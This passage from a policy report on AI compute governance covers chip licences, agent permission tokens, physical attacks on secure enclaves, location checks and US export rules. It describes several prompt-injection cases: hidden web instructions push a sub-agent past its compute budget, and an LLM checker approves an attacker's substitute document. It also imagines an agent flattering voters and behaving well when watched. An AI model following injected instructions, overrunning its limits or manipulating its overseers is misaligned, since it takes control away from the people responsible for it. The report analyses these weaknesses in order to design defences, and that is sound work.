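The token and the licence also stop different parties. If an agent with 50 chips misbehaves, an honest operator can decline to renew its token, and the scheduler can stop its jobs at the next check. Using the licence to stop the agent would be slower and could cut off other customers who share the chips. If the operator misbehaves, the licensing body has to wait for the licences to lapse.

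Some software systems can withdraw authority automatically. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious event. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second event, when its score is 0.39, and loses all its permissions after the third. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) specifies tokens that authorise one action and then become invalid. Such a token suits a payment better than a training run that lasts for weeks.

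The licensing body could shorten its licences too. Renewing 10,000 chips every 15 minutes would take about 11 signatures a second, which is easy for a computer. If each machine also spent 1.16 seconds on attestation every 15 minutes, and did no other work in that time, it would lose about 0.13% of its capacity. Dependence on the licensing body is a bigger problem. An outage there of more than 15 minutes would stop all 10,000 chips, and the body's staff could shut down the operator's business almost at once. Seven days is a long time to leave a dishonest operator running, but it also gives an honest one time to resolve a lost message or contest a mistaken refusal.

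### The chip sees operations, and the chain describes tasks

A chip can measure elapsed time, operations and bytes, and it can test whether a particular key made a signature. A permission chain refers to people, projects and files, so joining the two means translating permissions into terms the chip can check, which loses information. For example, "The team may use 50,000 chip-hours to test model M" might become a public key, a program's hash and a number of hours. The chip can check all three, but it can't determine whether the person who used the key belongs to the team, or what the test is for.

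In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) studied a small version of this problem. They kept an agent's signing keys in protected hardware, so that nobody could steal them by tricking the agent into reading them out. But the hardware would still sign anything that arrived through a valid session, including a document that an attacker had persuaded the agent to submit. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the signing device taking the place of the compiler.

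Software checks run before a request reaches the hardware. The most reliable check works when the user knows exactly what the agent should sign. The user stores a hash of the document before the agent reads anything from outside, and the system refuses to sign a document with a different hash. When nobody can supply a hash in advance, a language model compares the request with the user's instructions, and a person has to approve the request. In 144 trials with models that followed injected instructions, the full set of checks reduced successful attacks from 18.1% to zero.

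The language model contributed less to this result than the hashes and the human approvals. When an attacker gave the substitute document a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials.

For compute, a team could store the hashes of a program, a model and a dataset before its agent starts work, and the scheduler could refuse any job that used something else. This would suit a fully planned experiment but would be far too restrictive for an agent that decides which experiments to run. In that case, a person would have to approve the agent's choices or accept a looser limit.

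Two cases show how the hardware and the software can reach different answers.

In one example, a sub-agent has permission to use 100 chip-hours to test model M. The scheduler receives the sub-agent's requests through the team's account, which has no field for the sub-agent's limit. Hidden instructions on a web page lead the sub-agent to submit a job that would train a new model and needs 300 chip-hours. The job passes every hardware check because the machine passes attestation, the program is on the approved list, and the chips have enough licensed time. The chips run the job, and the sub-agent exceeds its limit by 200 chip-hours.

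A scheduler that read the sub-agent's own token would catch this excess. But if the forbidden training run had needed only 90 chip-hours, it would have fit within the token's limit, and the scheduler would have to recognise that training was the wrong kind of work. Sharma acknowledges this limitation in EHV, which restricts a model's output to a list of permitted actions. If a listed action has a harmful purpose, the system still carries it out and signs a compliance record showing no violation.

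In the other case, a technician replaces a broken chip with a spare. The sub-agent's tokens are valid, every budget has room, and the machine is free, so the scheduler sends a job there. But the spare isn't on the licensing body's list, so it has no licence and won't run, and the job fails even though nobody has done anything wrong. To avoid this, the scheduler would have to check each chip's licence before assigning it work, and the operator would need a quick way to transfer a licence from a broken chip to its replacement.

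### A licence whose size depends on public support

Someone still has to decide how large the first grant should be. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra and colleagues propose letting the people an AI agent affects decide. Their formula turns contributions for and against the agent into a compute budget.

People contribute afresh in each round, in a special currency that only verified people hold, so neither the agent nor its computing budget can buy votes. If supporters contribute *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, and objectors contribute *z₁*, *z₂* and so on, the effective support on each side is:

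*S⁺* = (√*x₁* + √*x₂* + …)²

*S⁻* = (√*z₁* + √*z₂* + …)²

This method, called quadratic funding, gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters win even though they contribute only 20 in total, because their effective total is (5 × √4)² = 100, while the objector's is (√36)² = 36.

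The agent receives authorisation (*D* = 1) only if it passes these tests, and otherwise *D* = 0:

- an outside safety assessment permits it to run
- *S⁺* reaches a minimum level, so that a tiny group cannot approve an agent that everyone else has ignored
- *S⁺ − S⁻* reaches a required margin, which is at least as high for starting an agent as for letting one continue

The compute it may use is then:

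*β* = *D* × min(*Γ*, *ρ*(*S⁺ − S⁻*, *μ*))

Here *Γ* is a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise, *ρ* converts net support into compute, and *μ* sets how much compute a given level of net support yields. Suppose the minimum support is 50, the margin is 40 to start and 20 to continue, each point of net support is worth 1,000 chip-hours, and the ceiling is 80,000. Net support in the example is 64, so the agent gets 64,000 chip-hours. If one supporter drops out in the next round, *S⁺* falls to 64 and net support to 28. That is enough for the agent to continue with 28,000 chip-hours, but a new agent with the same support could not start.

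The formula depends heavily on knowing which contributors are separate people. If the objector could pose as nine people who contributed 4 each, *S⁻* would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would lose. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this.

The resulting licence names the model, the budget *β*, the start and end of the permitted period, and the policy that applies. The community decides once per round, while the chip checks the remaining budget at every use without contacting anyone. This makes the licence the first grant in a chain, and its budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time. A chip that only counted hours could not enforce the part of the licence that names the model. For that, the design relies on attestation and flexHEG, which would also enforce the ceiling *Γ*. A community that changed its mind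 halfway through a round would have to wait for the next decision, so a long round delays changes just as a long licence does.

Chandra and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how people behave, authorisation depends on how many people support it and how strongly, and less on their wealth. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge. They have not tested the model with real voters or chips.

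They also limit the kinds of agent it should govern. The affected community must be identifiable, the harm must be reversible, and the agent's impact must grow with the compute it uses. There should be real disagreement about the agent, and someone must be able to establish afterwards what it did. An agent that allocates electricity in a city fits well, but a general chatbot doesn't because almost anyone might be affected, and a weapon is excluded because its harm cannot be undone. A person or an institution must judge whether the agent caused harm. If a finding of harm survives any appeal, the company running the agent loses a deposit to the objectors who were harmed.

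Chandra and colleagues do not solve the problem that the agent may influence the people who vote on it. It has no currency of its own, but it can flatter users, behave well when they are watching, or flood a discussion with favourable comments. In the example, persuading one more person to contribute 4 would raise *S⁺* from 100 to 144 and net support from 64 to 108. The agent's budget would then rise from 64,000 chip-hours to the ceiling of 80,000, and it could use the extra chip-hours to persuade more people. Basing penalties on what the agent verifiably did, rather than on its popularity, reduces the incentive to manipulate voters. But the vote still depends on their opinions, so the safety ceiling is the only fixed limit on what a persuasive agent could gain.

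## Does the protection hold when the chip's owner is the adversary?

Every design for joining a chip licence to a permission chain depends on hardware in the operator's building, which the operator can physically open. The licensing body accepts a scheduler because a server's processor has signed a report about it, and accepts a count of chip-hours because the chips recorded it.

### Built to protect the customer

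In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes an enclave as a way to separate the roles of running a chip, securing it, and controlling the data it works on. In a commercial cloud, the customer needs protection from intruders, other tenants and the operator's own software. With AMD's version, the customer still has to trust AMD, and also has to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to carry out invasive attacks on the hardware, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

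Chip makers gave up resistance to physical attack so that enclaves could protect terabytes of memory with little slowdown, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The enclaves therefore depend on the cloud company to guard the building. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a customer who rents from a large, reputable cloud.

Hardware security usually protects a chip's users, but a compute licence has to be enforced against them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that when someone monitors AI chips for compliance, the chips' users become possible attackers.

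| | Commercial enclave | Compute licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the protection | The customer | The licensing body |
| Who might attack it | An intruder, another tenant or the operator's administrators | The operator that owns the chips |
| Who guards the building | The operator | The operator |

Researchers who build on commercial enclaves usually inherit the problem in the last row, as Omega and KNOX do. Similarly, *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of an AI model, assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware or swaps one GPU for another.

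### What researchers showed in 2025

In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that obtained an attestation key from an Intel server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack required physical access and second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. A month later, in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the result to newer servers, including some that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

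Earlier work put the cost of a similar set-up at about $170,000. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

Using an Intel key, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running workloads without enclave protection. They didn't need to extract a GPU's fused key because they could present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. The findings therefore weaken the case for attestation much more than the case for a licence counter inside an AI chip, which the team did not test.

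The chip makers replied that they had not promised to stop these attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD did issue firmware updates for a later flaw that attackers could exploit with software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

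*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) quotes Intel as saying that full protection would significantly raise the cost of its products. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, combined with protections like Intel's, reduced the risk to GPUs.

Customers could easily have missed these limits. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) listed "basic" physical attacks among the threats Nvidia meant to stop and excluded only "sophisticated" ones. Two years later, hobbyist equipment was enough for a successful physical attack. Goodin also found that Nvidia claimed protection against anyone with physical access to the servers, and that more than a dozen other organisations had made similar confusing or false claims.

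Schneier objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to counter. This seems a little harsh where cloud customers are concerned, since enclaves do protect them from other tenants and remote intruders. But the objection is hard for a licensing body to answer, because the chip makers have said, in effect, that they did not design these products to resist the chip's owner, whom a licence has to bind.

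The chip makers' position has changed little since then. AMD's firmware now runs a start-up check against one earlier type of physical attack and includes the result in attestation reports. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) reported another physical attack that could forge attestation on Intel servers. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device used in the attack costs under $200, and both companies again called the attack out of scope.

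### One key can vouch for many machines

Someone who extracts an attestation key from one Intel server can use it to sign false reports on any processor. This matters for a permission chain because many of its checks can depend on a single report.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 licensed chips extracts a key from a single server. The operator writes a scheduler that ignores every budget, including the laboratory's, and uses the key to sign a report stating that the approved scheduler is running in an enclave. The licensing body checks the report, finds nothing wrong, and signs 10,000 chip licences that name the false scheduler's public key. The chips will then accept any job ticket from the operator's software.

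The chips' own counters still cap the total, but nothing enforces the four grants below the first. A sub-agent can use far more than its 100 chip-hours, and the tokens will still look valid.

The loss is worse where the chain protects a secret. A laboratory that releases its decryption key only to attested machines would send the key to the operator's unprotected machine, and the operator could copy the model's weights. Location checks can fail in the same way. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who copies a chip's private key to a second chip in a different place can use the second chip to respond to location checks meant for the first.

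Sharing one secret among many machines makes it much more likely to leak. Chuang and colleagues studied Secret Network, a blockchain system whose validators (the machines that check its transactions) all kept the same master key in their enclaves, so breaking into one enclave was enough to get it. With eight chips to a server, the operator in the example has 1,250 servers. If they all held the same secret, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one would leak it would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰, or about 71%.

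*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who works on enclave networks, argues that having more operators run the same calculation makes the result more reliable, because one honest operator can expose a false result. But when several operators hold the same secret, each is another place to steal it from. For compute, this favours having several parties keep copies of the usage accounts, while each machine keeps its own key.

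### Separate keys and known sites

Each Nvidia GPU already has its own fused key, with a certificate that Nvidia can revoke, and Nertney says that Nvidia destroys every other copy of the key during manufacture. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key only if the verifier checks for a particular machine. If it accepts any genuine certificate, the operator can use one stolen key to pass off a thousand false servers as genuine. If it has a list of 1,250 certificates and accepts each one once, the operator can pass off only one false server per stolen key, and using the key twice creates a visible duplicate. One false server would still be enough to defeat the protection if it ran the scheduler.

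A simpler weakness of revocation is that someone has to know about the theft. A report signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one, and an owner who extracts a key from their own server has no reason to disclose it. An isolated data centre that checks certificates locally may also have an out-of-date revocation list.

Many enclave users now admit only known machines. According to the essay on enclave networks, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Intel advises anyone who relies on a platform to find out how well its owner protects it physically, and says owners can show which platforms they control. Intel has also published a specification for a signed statement of ownership, but the tools for using it had not shipped when the essay appeared.

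Attestation alone does not supply this information. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to the connection it came through. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a different machine after the client had verified a genuine one.

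An ownership statement helps a cloud customer confirm that a server is in Microsoft's data centre. It helps a licensing body much less. If Operator A signs a statement that it controls a server, the licensing body learns only that the server is controlled by the company it is trying to check. Someone other than the operator has to confirm where the server is and who controls it. The Proof of Cloud project sends human witnesses to confirm that specific hardware is under a given provider's control. This is close to an inspection and, like an inspection, takes time for each machine.

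### Enclosures that show damage and enclosures that react

The alternative is to make the hardware itself harder to attack. People often call such hardware "tamper-proof", but O’Gara and colleagues reserve that term for protection that no relevant attacker could afford to break. They define the more realistic options roughly as follows:

- Tamper-resistant protection costs too much for some attackers to defeat, but not for all of them.
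- Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked the device.
- Tamper-respondent protection, which other writers call tamper-responsive, reacts to an attack, for example by deleting keys.

A tamper-evident seal can be fairly simple, because it only has to show signs of tampering when an inspector looks at it. Petrie and Aarne consider it suitable against adversaries who want to cheat in secret. An adversary who doesn't mind discovery can break the seal and carry on, so Petrie and Aarne propose a responsive enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering. FlexHEG's enclosure could wipe the chip's keys, which stops the chip from proving anything about itself, and also blow tiny fuses inside the chip, which stops it from working at all.

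The reaction depends on detecting the attack. One option is a fine electrical mesh around the chip, whose readings change when someone cuts it. Another is a radio signal inside the enclosure, which reflects differently if anything moves. Both need power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is switched off or in transit. A battery would help keep the detection running. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an enclosure whose small manufacturing variations generate the key. Damaging the enclosure changes these variations, so the key cannot be recreated even if the power was off during the attack.

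Manufacturers have used responsive enclosures for years in small devices that store bank keys. AI chips are harder to enclose because they draw hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape without leaving a gap that an attacker could use. Sealed chips are also difficult to repair.

False alarms could be expensive. If each chip had one false alarm per century, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or two a week. If each alarm only wiped a chip's key, and the licensing body could restore the key after an inspection, that rate might be tolerable. Permanently losing two chips a week would be much harder to accept. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several chips could share an enclosure, which would reduce the number of enclosures but mean that each false alarm affected several chips.

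Designers can also avoid relying on a single barrier. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of independent security blocks in every chip, so that disabling one would achieve little. O'Gara and colleagues suggest protections that monitor and trigger one another, and varied chip designs so that one successful attack would not work on all of them. They add that owners replace AI chips every few years, so attackers must start again if each new generation fixes the last one's flaws.

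None of these protections is ready to withstand a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that destroy their own capabilities after tampering as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to five years to develop. Aarne and Petrie warn that engineers cannot verify physical defences mathematically, as they can some software. Confidence would have to come from testing the enclosure against skilled attackers.

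### How much security is enough?

Ansari argues that a compute licence can work with imperfect hardware if it makes cheating cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and makes cheating by states detectable. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks records of nuclear material, visits sites and uses cameras and seals, but cannot physically stop a country from breaking its promises.

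Inspection suits this aim because large-scale cheating leaves more to find. If an operator has tampered with *k* of its *N* chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one is about 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. For 50 inspections among 10,000 chips:

| Chips tampered with | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 10 | 5% |

These figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips and always recognise tampering. The inspectors also need to choose the chips themselves, without telling the operator in advance which ones they will open. Ansari considers physical inspection possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests filling the gaps with tamper-evident cameras, because it considers the security problems of chips in untrusted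 surroundings severe and unsolved.

Whether this is enough depends on the rule. Aarne and Petrie observe that breaking a limit on developing AI would take a large number of compromised chips, whereas breaking a rule on using or fine-tuning a finished model could take only a few. The table is therefore encouraging for limits on development but discouraging for rules on use and fine-tuning. Inspectors also have to detect tampering in time. If a forbidden training run takes two months and inspectors come once a year, they may find the tampered chips long after the operator has copied the model elsewhere.

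The argument is most convincing for an ordinary company, whose executives can go to prison, whose customers can leave, and whose suppliers can refuse to sell it more chips. Ansari expects such a company to look for weak firmware or disguise its workloads before it takes a chip apart, and secure boot and signed firmware already make some of that harder. A modest chance of discovery could be enough to deter it if the penalty exceeds what it would gain, but that gain might be very large for a laboratory racing to build the most capable model.

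A criminal group is harder to deter because inspectors don't know where it is. It may need only a few stolen chips, and Ansari thinks well-resourced groups could carry out selective physical attacks. Against such a group, the hardware has to prevent misuse instead of just recording it, which favours enclosures that disable the chip. But a group that wants only a few chips can probably find some with no licence check, so this protection may mostly matter for chips worth stealing in bulk.

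Ansari argues that a state would find it implausibly expensive to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. That seems right for attacks that require a specialised laboratory, but the 2025 results make it less convincing for attestation. The essay on enclave networks puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. At that rate, one team working round the clock could attack all 1,250 servers in 13 days, and it would need to attack only one server if the verifier accepted any genuine key. A state can also order a cloud company to cooperate, so the people protecting the servers may be working for the attacker.

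Detecting tampering restrains a state only if other states are willing to respond. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between countries that would spend heavily on cheating but avoid getting caught and countries that would cheat openly. Tamper evidence can restrain the first group, since they would lose the agreement if they were discovered. It gives other states a warning about the second group, and a tamper-responsive enclosure may delay that group until they find a way around it.

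Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. A flaw hidden in the design or added at the factory would be in every chip from that production run. The enclosures would be intact, the keys genuine and the seals unbroken. Inspectors would find no difference between one chip and another, so they would need to cut some open and compare them with a design they had reason to trust.

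## What have governments and chip makers put in place?

So far, governments and chip makers have done much more to locate AI chips than to make the chips block forbidden work. This is partly a political choice and partly because the mechanisms for locating chips are closer to being ready.

### How ready are the mechanisms?

In April 2026, Ansari gathered 20 mechanisms from policy proposals. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims about how people use them, and seven enforce rules. Ansari graded each mechanism's readiness, and gave some a second grade where a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

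| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG, hardware licences and off-switches |
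| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that several parties must approve, limits inside chips on linking them together |

A deployable mechanism may still be easy to cheat. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A data centre's electricity use can reveal a large computing job, but the job might be a climate simulation rather than AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often such false alarms would occur.

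Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. These include counting operations on the chip, switching off chips used to break the rules, and proving how a developer trained a model. A verifier would check such a proof by repeating parts of the training, much as with flexHEG's audit logs. A national regulator needs these mechanisms less, because it can demand a company's records and punish the company for lying. Countries in a treaty have no such power over one another, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on each other's honesty.

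Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use. But engineers added them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari would use them only where cloud providers cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

That may be too slow. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors, so rules binding a few companies could cover nearly every leading AI chip. If China starts making comparable chips in large numbers, foreign rules won't cover them.

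Existing laws on AI training don't rely on hardware checks. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the developers supply the figures. The United States had a reporting threshold from October 2023 until January 2025, when a new executive order revoked it. Britain tests models by voluntary agreement. According to Ansari, none of the three had an independent technical way to check the compute developers reported.

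### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

Location checks are closer to wide use because they can run as software on existing chips. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns it, and the landmark measures the round-trip time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

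*d* = 200 × *t*/2 km

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 200 × 5 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. If a chip replies in 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen. Even a radio signal travelling at the speed of light could cover only 1,500 km each way in that time.

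An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Replies are often slow even when the operator hasn't delayed them, because cables rarely run straight and busy networks add delay. A 30-millisecond reply gives a radius of 3,000 km, which includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, so it can't show which city the chip is in. The landmark can try again, because one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby. With several landmarks, the chip must be inside all of their circles.

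Locating a chip precisely is harder because the time it spends signing its reply counts as travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. If a data centre is 100 km from a border, a landmark beside the data centre would have to receive the reply within 1 millisecond to show that the chip had not crossed the border.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software system for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. Ansari notes that the plan calls for several dozen landmarks. For comparison, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a man arrested in October 2026 on charges of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers, with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

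Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that inspections cost more than signal checks, and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few resources for inspections. A September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signal checks more cost-effective and recommended combining them with a small number of inspections.

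Inspectors would still be needed because the check only works if the chip replies. A chip doesn't reply if it is stored in a warehouse, installed in a data centre without an internet connection, or smuggled into China and kept offline. Treating every chip that doesn't reply as smuggled would accuse many honest owners, but if nobody follows up, smugglers can avoid detection by disconnecting their chips.

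Someone with a copied key can use it to answer a location check from the wrong place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. The method reached up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that operators could send location signals through proxy servers. That would fool a system that relied on internet addresses, but not one that timed signed replies, because a proxy can only add delay. Hoefer's stronger argument is that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

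### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a location check of this kind. Before the software's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it would estimate a chip's position from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

Nvidia introduced its chip-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a small program that sends data about their chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The service tracks the chips' condition and can run attestation.

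Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

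The scale of smuggling is probably much larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. In October, Nvidia dismissed the known diversion as insignificant, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's evidence, in which indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents.

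The new requirement should make it harder to resell chips unnoticed, but it applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign buyer. The monitoring program runs on the customer's machines, where a dishonest administrator could interfere with it or turn it off. Nvidia's installation guide limits attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs, and to systems that aren't in confidential mode. The software can monitor older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but without attestation to back up its reports.

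If a neocloud's chips stopped reporting, Nvidia could notice long before its next site visit, but it could not use Fleet Intelligence to stop the chips. At the launch, Nvidia said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors, an important assurance for foreign buyers who worry about American control.

Some resellers accept the new controls as a condition of doing business. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has an office in Malaysia. He feared that extra checks would slow sales to honest customers, but said he would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get approval.

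### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of monitoring for AI chips sent abroad. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Huizenga, a Michigan congressman, then proposed a revised text for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported or transferred abroad.

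Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another approved organisation, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that measure signal delay
- another method that reliably shows nobody has diverted the chip

A chip maker might therefore comply without changing its products. Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to regulate chips inside the United States. These clauses limit how officials can interpret the Act, but they don't forbid kill switches under other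 laws, because the text leaves Commerce's existing powers intact.

Huizenga's June text is weaker than earlier versions in at least two ways. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in 2025 would have required licensed exporters to promptly report credible signs of diversion, while the June text only allows Commerce to require reports of failed checks. The March version also required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only as far as they fit Commerce's recommendations to Congress. The final version may differ again, since a Reuters summary carried by The Standard in December describes notifying the government as part of the bill.

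If the Act became law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by December. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take two more years to require them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that these deadlines are far too long for such a fast-changing field. Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", because operators who know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment. Both problems can be fixed, since the deadlines are maximums and nothing in the text stops Commerce from ordering surprise audits.

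Another clause would let Commerce waive the requirements if they strain American competitiveness too much while large numbers of foreign chips escape them. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision. Ansari raises the same problem about China's chip industry.

Supporters argue that the Act requires little of companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that operators already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and compares this with confirming that a chip is within 50 miles (80 km) of where it should be. Doing so by signal delay alone would require a round trip of less than 0.8 milliseconds and a landmark very close to the data centre. A few dozen landmarks could not provide this precision worldwide, although they could often show which country or region a chip was in.

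The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's text is less reassuring because it allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. The Act also has conservative support. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States has no idea where its most important chips go.

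The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him that the company could comply, though they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

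The association's objection is much weaker now that Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence for some customers. An objection about determined smugglers would be stronger, because nobody has shown that software checks work at scale against owners who want to defeat them.

By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence bill. People familiar with the talks said the Act had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

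### When a Chinese company rents the chips

Location checks can't catch a buyer who leaves the chips where they are and rents them to someone in China. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to curb such rentals. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

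Under the rule, the need for a licence also depends on who will use the chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that since 19 November, certain shipments have needed a licence if they are going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China. An operator that already has the chips can also need a licence to start using them to supply such a company.

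In permission chain terms, this rule limits the access an operator may grant. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 10,000 chips and rents 4,000 of them to a laboratory headquartered in Beijing. All 10,000 are in the right country, so they pass every location check, and Fleet Intelligence detects no problems with them. The operator may still be breaking the rule, because it has given a customer access it had no permission to give.

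The chips can't detect this, so enforcement depends on the operator's customer records and on whether customers are who they claim to be. Customers may also split their work across providers. Ansari notes that a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations, the amount used for the AI model BLOOM, could in theory be hidden as 58 runs of 10²². If each provider sees only a few of these, none may realise that it is supplying significant computing power. Providers would have to share information about their customers to catch this.

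The rule's legal basis may also need strengthening. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power to license remote use of controlled chips. Nvidia supports such legislation and says it is applying the new rule worldwide.

### Observing, reporting and restraining

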